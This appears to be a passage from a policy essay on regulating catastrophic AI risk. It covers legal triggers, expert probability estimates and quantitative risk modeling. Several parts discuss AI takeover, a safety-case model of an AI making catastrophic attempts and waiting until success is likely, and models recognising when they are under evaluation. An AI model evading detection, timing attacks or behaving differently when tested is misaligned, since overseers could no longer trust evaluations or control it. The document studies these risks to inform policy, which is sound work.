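*Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, makes a similar complaint. It describes both the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as precautionary. AEI objects that the EU prohibited some uses outright, such as inferring emotions at work, whatever an assessment of the trade-offs might show. It wants regulators to examine the worst case of withholding a technology, including the benefits people would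 never receive, as carefully as the worst case of releasing it.

Those benefits could be large. Suppose a ban on new models removed the whole risk in scenario C, which is 10,000 expected deaths a year, but delayed medicines that would have saved 20,000 people a year. The ban would fail an expected-harm test but be justified under maximin, because 100 million deaths in one disaster is a far worse outcome than 20,000 a year. Critics of precaution think this shows that following maximin means neglecting real patients to prevent a disaster that will probably never happen. A defender can answer that the world would recover from a delay in medicine but might not recover from the disaster. That answer is good where extinction is at stake but weaker for scenario C, which most of humanity would survive.

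AEI holds that governments should consider blocking a release, even without probability estimates, when it is no longer prudent to wait and learn. This is almost exactly Sunstein's test. The disagreement is mostly over whether AI has reached that point.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a more radical conclusion about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Weitzman did use probabilities, but showed that under certain conditions the most extreme outcomes, about which people know least, determine the whole result. The argument has five steps:

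1. An extra dollar is worth more to people who are poor. If *C* is future consumption as a fraction of today's, economists often set the value of an extra unit of consumption at *C*^−η, where η measures aversion to risk. When η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth.
2. To decide how much to give up now for a guaranteed extra unit later, a society averages that value over all the possible futures. It calculates the expected value of *C*^−η.
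3. If the growth rate of consumption follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the average is finite. Disastrous outcomes become unlikely faster than an extra dollar becomes valuable.
4. In reality, nobody knows the spread. People estimate it from a limited number of observations, and the true spread may be much wider. Allowing for this replaces the bell curve with one that has thicker tails, so extreme outcomes are more likely.
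5. With those tails, the average is infinite. The society should apparently give up almost everything it has today to secure a tiny but certain gain in the future.

Whether the average is finite depends on how thick the tail is. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *x* of today's level shrinks in proportion to *x*^*k*, the average is finite only when *k* is greater than η. The table uses invented probabilities to compare a thin tail (*k* = 3) with a thick one (*k* = 1), with η = 2.

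| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Thin tail: probability | Probability × value | Thick tail: probability | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the thin tail, each row adds a tenth as much as the one before, so the total never exceeds about 0.11. With the thick tail, each row adds ten times as much, so the total grows without limit.

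A probability floor would make the thick-tail total finite, but the total would then depend on the floor. Ignoring outcomes less likely than one in a million gives a total of about 1.1 million, while a floor of one in a billion gives about 1.1 billion. Weitzman instead kept the total finite by limiting how bad the loss of civilization could be, and found that the answer depended heavily on that limit.

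William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for work on climate economics, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal but argued that the theorem holds only if the distribution's tail is thick enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption implies that people would pay almost anything to avoid even the tiniest chance of losing everything, which they plainly don't. Nordhaus also tested extreme assumptions in a model of the climate and the economy. The model produced ruin only when the climate was very sensitive, damage rose very steeply and governments failed to respond.

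Nordhaus's reply refutes the claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis always breaks down when catastrophe is possible. His point about governments responding is less reassuring for AI, because climate damage builds up over decades, while an engineered pandemic could spread within weeks. But Weitzman's theorem doesn't show that AI risk has a thick tail. He listed runaway computer systems among other possible catastrophes without deriving a distribution for them. The theorem gives a legislature reason to distrust any calculation that leaves out extreme outcomes, but it doesn't justify unlimited spending to prevent them.

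### AI rules with other triggers

A legislature can base a rule's trigger on something other than probability. It still needs a reason to think the trigger has some connection to danger, but nobody has to prove how likely a catastrophe is before the rule applies.

#### Computing power

The most familiar examples are the triggers of 10^26 training operations in the state laws and 10^25 in the EU's. They are easy to apply early, because a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts. They also cover large models whose dangers nobody has thought of. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes computing power as the common first measure for identifying models that need closer oversight, but notes that there is no standard way to measure it.

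The trigger misses dangerous models that take less computing power to train. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. The state laws also count later fine-tuning. If Kaplan's totals include it, these models are not "frontier models" in California, New York or Illinois. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained at least one larger model, but the laws would not require it to publish risk summaries when it released these models, as they do for frontier models.

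Lowering the compute threshold would help only for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, which is below even the EU's threshold. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would also cover more harmless models that use the same amount of computing.

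#### Capability red lines

A red line prohibits models that have a certain ability, or that have it without specified safeguards. For example, a law might forbid the release of any model that can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. It would apply to models of any size, and nobody would have to estimate how many people want to release a virus.

In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the point at which their models' risks would be intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define such thresholds too. Raman and colleagues recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, so that a developer stops well before the dangerous point.

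A red line covers only the abilities on its list, and only if tests reveal them. Raman and colleagues treat models that deceive their evaluators as a separate risk. They also worry that a focus on dramatic misuse distracts from harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination. They call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, since a model that can explain how a virus spreads may be more useful to vaccine researchers than to terrorists.

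Red lines also don't remove probability entirely. If a model gives a novice correct instructions in one attempt out of 200, someone has to decide whether it "can" do so. This is much easier than estimating how likely an attack is, because testers can repeat the attempt thousands of times.

#### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The ban would apply however unlikely a catastrophe was, even in scenario D, the one-in-a-billion chance that everyone dies. It would also apply before anyone built the dangerous system, which matters if a loss of control would be irreversible.

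The list of precursors is necessary because a ban on finished superintelligence alone might come too late, but it is also the part of the bill most likely to prohibit too much. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in a November 2026 article headlined "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...". Banning a trait that ordinary products already have would take away benefits people have now to prevent a danger that may never arise. But if legislators define the traits more narrowly, developers can build systems that fall just outside the definitions and still pose most of the risk.

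In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. It would not affect most existing uses of AI, but legislators would have to distinguish AI that improves itself from AI that helps human programmers write the next model's code. Neither ban alone would bind developers in other countries.

#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever carries on a dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would apply this rule to frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, wrote the bill. It argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is locked inside a few companies' labs.

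The bill sets a minimum severity but generally no minimum probability. A developer would be liable if its models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Deaths count whether they come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models. This closes a gap in the state laws, which count only single incidents. Developers that publish their models' weights face a mild likelihood test, because they are liable for five years but only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes.

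Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. The bill covers only developers that have carried out a training run above a computing threshold, provisionally 10^26 operations. Under the bill's definitions, these developers would also be liable for their smaller models if those models were capable of causing a catastrophe.

The most serious weakness of strict liability is that a developer can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a model that could cause scenario C. At $7 million a life, the expected loss to society is $70 billion a year, but the company can lose only its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. If an accident killed 1,000 people, the company could pay the roughly $7 billion in damages, so strict liability works much better for disasters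 of that size.

Requiring developers to carry insurance or prove that funds are available would make some larger claims collectible, but the model bill requires neither, and no insurer could cover 100 million deaths. Liability also leaves the probability estimate to the developer. A company that sincerely believes its model is harmless will see no reason to take precautions, and the law will correct it only after people have died.

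#### The same three models under each rule

The table applies these rules to three hypothetical models. The red line in this example covers only help with making viruses.

| Rule | Small model that helps novices make a virus | Large, harmless model | Large model with a danger nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger of 10^26 operations | Misses it | Covers it | Covers it |
| Red line | Covers it, if tests reveal the ability | Leaves it alone | Misses it |
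| Superintelligence ban | Covers it only if it has a listed trait | Covers it only if it has a listed trait | Covers it only if it has a listed trait |
| Strict liability under the model bill | Applies after a catastrophe, if the developer has also trained a large model | Never applies | Applies after a catastrophe |

A legislature could require safety assessments for any model that meets either the computing trigger or a red line, which would cover all three models. The harmless model's developer would pay for an unnecessary assessment but could still release the model. A ban with the same two triggers would deny the harmless model to everyone who could have benefited from it.

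## How likely experts think catastrophic AI harms are

If AI catastrophes are likely, a conjunctive test covers them, and the main objection to the test is much weaker. Expert estimates support the view that disasters killing dozens of people are likely. For disasters that kill hundreds of millions, typical forecasts are much lower, and some experts' estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

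### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, ranging from discrimination to weapons. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

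Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or a comparable harm to society, such as the collapse of democracy around the world.

Assuming no new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both fell to 12 percent. The estimates for environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power also stayed above 10 percent, and none fell below 5 percent.

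Saeri and colleagues write both "more than" and "at least" 10 percent for the 18 risks. The difference hardly matters, since they use 10 percent only as a reference point and warn that small changes in the definitions of harm could move a risk above or below it. The 18 figures also don't show that some catastrophe is almost certain. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent likely, but many of them overlap. An AI-designed virus, for example, could count under both of the top two.

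A bigger problem for a legislator is that the estimates don't separate deaths from financial losses. The survey instructions, published by the research group MIT FutureTech, required an expert who foresaw several types of harm to use the most severe level among them. The harm could also accumulate over several events. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Five more years at that rate would add up to about $100 billion, though AI would cause only part of it.

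Laws in California, New York and Illinois count only single incidents with listed causes as catastrophes, so the study's 21 percent is not the chance of a catastrophe under those laws. That chance could be higher for some risks, because the laws require only a little over 50 deaths, not a million.

### Forecasts for smaller and larger disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute asks separate questions about disasters of different sizes. In May and June 2026 it surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). It asked them how likely AI is to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent, while the public's figure was 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters also gave a one-in-four chance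 that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. For the experts, that implies a chance of about 16 percent by then.

This forecast is the closest available match to the state laws, but not a very close one. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and the laws don't cover infrastructure failures that involve neither a crime nor a loss of control. The forecast also covers all AI, whereas the laws concern what each developer contributes. A 62 percent chance by 2050, spread evenly, is almost 4 percent a year. If ten developers contributed equally, each would account for about 0.4 percent a year.

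The estimates are far lower for a global catastrophe, which the survey defined as more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, dying within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The experts also gave estimates for two scenarios. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median estimate was 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the median was 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100.

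### Experts at both ends

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody, not even the US president, could stop them. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

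A week later, Christiano estimated the risk of an AI takeover in the next year alone. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, he called it "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that his reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Christiano thought many people would probably die in a takeover or soon afterwards. A takeover that killed nobody would meet the state laws' severity minimum only if it caused serious injuries or property damage on the required scale.

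Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a figure of 25 percent, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

The best evidence on low-end estimates comes from a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptical participants, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

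Group estimates seem to have changed less than Christiano's. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, thousands of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 percent for human extinction or something similar, and 10 percent on one version of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that such speculation distracts from present harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent. The experts' 0.3 percent in 2026 is near the top of that range, even though less time remains until 2030. But the 2026 survey closed in June, five months before Christiano's warning.

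### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap between 21.5 percent in the Delphi study and 0.3 percent in the forecasts must come from their different definitions of harm. A disaster that kills 2 million people, or one that costs $200 billion and kills nobody, counts in the Delphi study but not in the forecasts. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very high estimates can raise a great deal, while the forecasts are medians.

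The choice of respondents probably matters too. Some of the Delphi experts put themselves forward, and only a fifth of the 826 people the team invited through channels it could track completed the survey. People who specialize in a danger may also worry about it more than others do. Still, superforecasters are not more optimistic about everything, since they gave the 50-death event a higher probability than the AI experts did.

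Superforecasters have strong records in geopolitics, but their record on AI is weaker. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. People who expect slower progress will usually expect less danger by 2030, though these errors don't show that either group is wrong about catastrophes.

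A legislator can partly correct for this by using the conditional forecasts. Suppose that slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and that medians combined like ordinary averages. The experts' overall forecast of 0.3 percent would then imply a 24 percent chance of rapid progress. Someone who thought rapid progress was 60 percent likely would get an overall forecast of 0.63 percent.

Conditional estimates mislead people who forget the condition. Christiano's estimate of even odds assumes that AI development continues as fast as possible. His overall estimate is lower because he hopes governments will intervene. If a legislature cited the even odds to justify a law slowing development, it would be describing the risk without that law. That is the right figure for deciding whether to pass the law, but not for estimating the danger afterwards.

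### Which floors the estimates would pass

The table converts the estimates into yearly probabilities by spreading each one evenly over the period it covers. The floors of one in a thousand and one in a million come from rules about the risk to one person, but here they apply to the probability of the event.

| Estimate | Stated chance | Chance per year | Passes 1%? | Passes 1 in 1,000? | Passes 1 in 1 million? |
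|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, AI takeover | About 10% over the next year | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delphi study, dangerous capabilities, no new safeguards | 21.5% in 5 years | 4.7% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI experts, 50 deaths or $100 billion | 62% by 2050 | 3.9% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delphi study, a risk at the 5% minimum, with safeguards | 5% in 5 years | 1.02% | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Concerned group, existential catastrophe | 20% by 2100 | 1 in 340 | No | Yes | Yes |
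| AI experts, a tenth of humanity, rapid progress | 1% by 2030 | 1 in 450 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI experts, a tenth of humanity, overall | 0.3% by 2030 | 1 in 1,500 | No | No | Yes |
| Skeptical group, existential catastrophe | 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 62,000 | No | No | Yes |

An annual floor of one in a million would exclude none of these risks, since even the skeptics' estimate is 16 times higher. An annual floor of 1 percent would exclude existential catastrophe even if its chance of happening this century were 20 percent, as some people think. Amodei's 25 percent would be borderline, because it works out to 1.1 percent a year over 25 years but slightly less than 1 percent over 30.

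These conversions are rough because the risk may grow as AI improves, which would make the later years more dangerous than the average. The experts' overall estimate is below a floor of one in a thousand per year, but it would meet the same floor applied to the whole period up to 2030.

The law may cover some of the largest disasters because it covers smaller ones of the same kind. If a company treats AI-enabled cyberattacks as a single category, and attacks that kill a few hundred people are likely enough to meet the law's probability threshold, the company will have to assess the whole category, which includes the worst attacks. This helps less with a sudden loss of control, which might have no smaller and more likely version.

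### Whose number should a law use?

The three state laws don't specify how to combine conflicting estimates. Suppose five equally qualified experts estimate the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.6 and 6 percent. The highest estimate is 300 times the lowest. The result depends on how a regulator combines them:

| Method | Result | Passes 1%? | Passes 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
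| Median (the middle estimate) | 0.08% | No | No |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the five estimates multiplied together) | 0.20% | No | Yes |
| Mean | 1.35% | Yes | Yes |
| Highest estimate | 6% | Yes | Yes |

The mean is the right figure for expected harm if each expert is equally likely to be correct. A one-in-five chance that the true risk is 6 percent adds 1.2 percentage points to the mean by itself. But one expert then nearly decides the outcome, so whoever appointed that expert could have chosen it. If the most worried expert had said 4 percent instead of 6, the mean would have been 0.95 percent and the disaster would have failed the 1 percent test.

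A median is much harder to manipulate, because making an extreme estimate more extreme doesn't change it. It also fits the ordinary civil standard of proof, because if the five experts are equally likely to be correct, the median reaches the floor only when the true risk is more likely than not to reach it. But the median ignores how high the minority's estimates are. In this example, it would still be 0.08 percent if the two most worried experts thought the disaster was certain.

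The geometric mean suits estimates that differ by large factors, and it keeps one high figure from dominating. But low figures influence it heavily. If one of the five respondents answered zero, the result would be zero, whatever the other four answered.

A cautious upper value would be closest to the precautionary principle and to the EU's willingness to consider credible minority views. The highest estimate is a poor choice because any one expert could then make the law cover a disaster, and a larger panel is more likely to include someone with an extreme opinion. A high percentile, such as the 90th, is more stable.

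The best choice probably depends on what the law requires once a risk passes the floor. A duty to investigate is a small burden compared with a catastrophe, so a high percentile of the experts' estimates seems reasonable there. For a burdensome restriction, the mean makes more sense, because a legislature can compare the expected harm with the burden. The regulator could require experts with extreme estimates to justify them with evidence. Discarding the highest and lowest figures would be a mistake, because it would remove the possibility that matters most and cut the mean in this example to 0.24 percent.

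A regulator could also consult AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes leading models' weekly forecasts of catastrophic risks. As a group, these models approach superforecasters' accuracy on a test of forecasting skill. Their forecasts would be more up to date than a yearly survey, but some of the models presumably come from the companies the law would regulate. The regulator would still have to combine the models' answers, and it should choose the method before anyone gives an estimate, because afterwards each side will know which method favors it.

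## Whether the probability can be estimated well enough for the law

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past cases, because there are none. The surveys in the previous section asked experts to estimate the overall probability directly. Risk modelers instead break a disaster into steps, estimate each step and combine the results. For cyberattacks, this produces rough figures that could support a law with a very low probability floor, but often not one with a floor of 1 percent. For biological weapons, essential inputs are missing, and for loss of control, researchers have done little more than outline a method.

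### Building a probability from steps

The French nonprofit SaferAI has developed one of the most detailed methods. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk by multiplying three numbers: how often someone starts an attack, the chance that it succeeds, and the harm if it does. They work in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal gang that attacks a company with ransomware.
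2. Break each scenario into quantities: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Pick tests that indicate how much an AI model would help.
5. Ask experts how a given test score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers, including the experts' uncertainty.

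The fifth step is the least familiar. In an early trial, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts used an AI model's scores on hacking problems to estimate the chance that criminals would succeed at one stage of an attack on a large corporation. Experts give a most likely value and a range, then discuss their answers and revise them. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The result might be, for example, a 5 percent chance of more than $1 billion in damage in a year. A regulator could compare that directly with a conjunctive threshold, because both specify a probability and a severity.

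Few people know enough about both AI and a field such as ransomware, so SaferAI also uses AI models as stand-ins for experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is being estimated.

A second method comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of affecting the world, and trace how each could lead to harm. Assessors write down their assumptions and place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, which can each span a factor of ten or more. This way, they don't have to choose between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000 when the evidence can't distinguish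 them.

### A cyberattack, stage by stage

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) gives a worked example about criminals who take over a company's whole computer network. The stage probabilities come from a ransomware scenario in SaferAI's companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

| Stage | Chance of success if the earlier stages succeeded | Chance of getting this far |
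|---|---|---|
| Study the target | 100% | 100% |
| Get into the network | 60% | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 30% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 21% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 13.7% |
| Collect data | 90% | 12.3% |
| Get the data out | 85% | 10.4% |
| Do damage or collect money | 80% | 8.4% |

Anterola and colleagues assume that a powerful AI model would add 5,000 attempts a year to an existing 50,000, and that each success costs $4 million. With an 8.4 percent success rate, the extra attempts would succeed 420 times and cost about $1.7 billion a year.

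Anterola and colleagues also had a direct measurement. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. That 60 percent success rate means 3,000 successes and $12 billion a year. They used this rate in their totals and left the sevenfold gap between the two estimates as an open question.

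Part of the gap arises because the test fixes the route into the network. The better comparison may be with the later stages alone, whose probabilities multiply to 14 percent, still less than a quarter of the measured rate. The test also measured takeovers of a simulated network rather than ransomware attacks on a real company. With only ten attempts, six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent, and an earlier evaluation of the same model reported only three successes.

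Anterola and colleagues repeated the calculation for ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. They estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. This figure scales with their estimate of the harm from all cybercrime without AI, which is $500 billion a year. That estimate could plausibly be from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the added harm could range from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. If the developer admitted only vetted customers, the central estimate would fall to $320 million, but that rests on guesses about how well vetting keeps criminals out.

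#### From yearly harm to a single incident

These totals don't measure the risk defined in the state laws, which count only single incidents above a set minimum, such as $1 billion in property damage. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other common crimes that each cost far less.

The tables behind the total allow a rough estimate of how often larger incidents would occur. In two of the ten categories, the average successful attack costs over $1 billion. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, AI would add about one successful attack in these two categories every 380 years. A risk of that size falls below a 1 percent floor, even though the expected harm from all attacks is very large.

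A third category, attacks through software suppliers, could reverse the result. AI would add about one successful attack of this kind every three years, at an average cost of $500 million. If one in ten of those attacks cost more than $1 billion, the yearly chance of at least one incident that large would rise to about 3.7 percent, above the 1 percent floor. The tables give only the average cost, so we can't tell from them whether the risk is above or below the floor. Their figures also cover economic losses in general, not just the property damage that the laws count.

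### How errors carry through

Seven of the eight stages in the example are uncertain. If the true chance of success at each were a tenth higher than estimated (66 percent instead of 60, for example), the chance of a complete attack would nearly double, from 8.4 to 16 percent. An average of about 70 percent across the seven stages gives the experts' result, while 93 percent gives the result of the test. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but a panel that underestimates AI in general will underestimate the chance of success at every stage.

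Anterola and colleagues varied the values for only two stages of the attack, spreading to other machines and getting the data out, which testers had found to be the main obstacles. Across plausible values for those two stages, the chance of a complete attack ranged from about 5 to 12 percent.

Dependence between stages can matter even more. Multiplying the figures is correct if each one is the chance of success among attackers who have passed all the earlier stages. Those attackers are more skilled than average, and an expert may forget to allow for that. Suppose the figures in the table were instead success rates for all attackers, and anyone who could complete the hardest stage could complete all the others. The chance of a complete attack would then be 50 percent, the rate for the hardest stage, not 8.4 percent.

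Jackson and colleagues report that most current calculations treat the quantities they combine as independent, though an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modeling the connections quickly becomes laborious, because 5 quantities form 10 pairs and 10 quantities form 45. Jackson and colleagues also point out that any calculation covers only the scenarios someone chose to include, so the total is likely to be too low. This is a serious problem if a company uses the total to show that a risk falls below a legal threshold.

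### Why misuse is easier to model than loss of control

Cybercrime leaves records, such as the 859,532 complaints the FBI received in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) write that AI will probably break into weak systems before strong ones, so minor incidents should show how the danger is growing. Even for cybercrime, the evidence is thin. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine cyberattack scenarios SaferAI modeled.

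Biological attacks have stages too, from choosing an agent to releasing it, but hardly anyone has attempted a sophisticated one in modern times. Researchers therefore have to estimate a hypothetical attacker's chance of success without a record of real attacks to check their estimates against. A simple chain of stages can also understate the risk if it counts only one way to complete each stage. If an attacker could obtain a pathogen by any of three independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 27 percent.

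Experiments can estimate some of the stages. In 2024 the research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with the AI models of the time and plans made with the internet alone. Later models did better in Anthropic's own trials, where Claude Opus 4.5 raised scores on laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.97. But Anterola and colleagues found no test that outsiders had validated, that covered every stage and still had room to measure improvement, so they declined to propose a numerical threshold for biological risk.

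The risk of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate for a different reason: the system can change its behavior. Wisakanto and colleagues compare estimating this risk to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Engineers can estimate a power grid's risk of failure by combining the failure rates of its parts, but they can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates.

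*Safety Cases* (2024) nevertheless offers a starting point for an estimate. It separates the chance that an AI system makes at least one competent attempt at a catastrophe from the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one and shuts the system down. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the system ever makes an attempt, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 50 percent chance of discovery. A system that keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught would succeed about 2 percent of the time, so the overall risk would be about 0.2 percent.

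The arithmetic is easy, but nobody has good evidence for the inputs. The chance of an attempt depends on the system's goals, which crime statistics don't measure. A capable system might also wait until it was likely to succeed, so failed attempts by weaker systems would be a poor guide.

AI that automates AI research could make loss of control more likely. Anterola and colleagues gave up on modeling how such AI could lead to harm. They instead propose a trigger that is met when AI capabilities improve at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months. They calculate that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was 2.7 times faster than the trend. A regulator can use such a trigger to decide when to look harder, but not to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

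### What companies state in place of a probability

Companies' published safety policies rarely contain the numbers these methods need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI researchers published in December 2025, scored 12 companies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. No company scored above 10 percent on the criterion of stating its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company committed to a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often users can get around them.

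The scores measure what the policies promise rather than what companies do, and SaferAI favors the quantitative methods it scored the policies on. But a regulator trying to apply a probability floor to these policies would find almost nothing in them to compare it with.

Most of the policies use capability thresholds, in which the company names a dangerous ability and promises stronger safeguards if tests reveal it. But a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" doesn't specify how much help is too much, and companies name different abilities. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI placed the model in its "High" risk category and added safeguards. Mythos Preview succeeded three times as often, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the policy itself required no response.

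In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The developer might argue that the model can't cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model wouldn't try to cause it. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

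In a safety case, a company explains why it thinks a model is safe, but it usually doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* therefore recommends using risk calculations as evidence inside safety cases. Doubt also accumulates in long arguments. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent claims and the company is 99 percent sure of each, it can be only 82 percent sure that all of them are true. The remaining 18 percent is the chance that at least one claim is false, which is different from the chance of a catastrophe.

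### Models that suspect a test

Capability thresholds, safety cases and risk calculations all use test results, but AI models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

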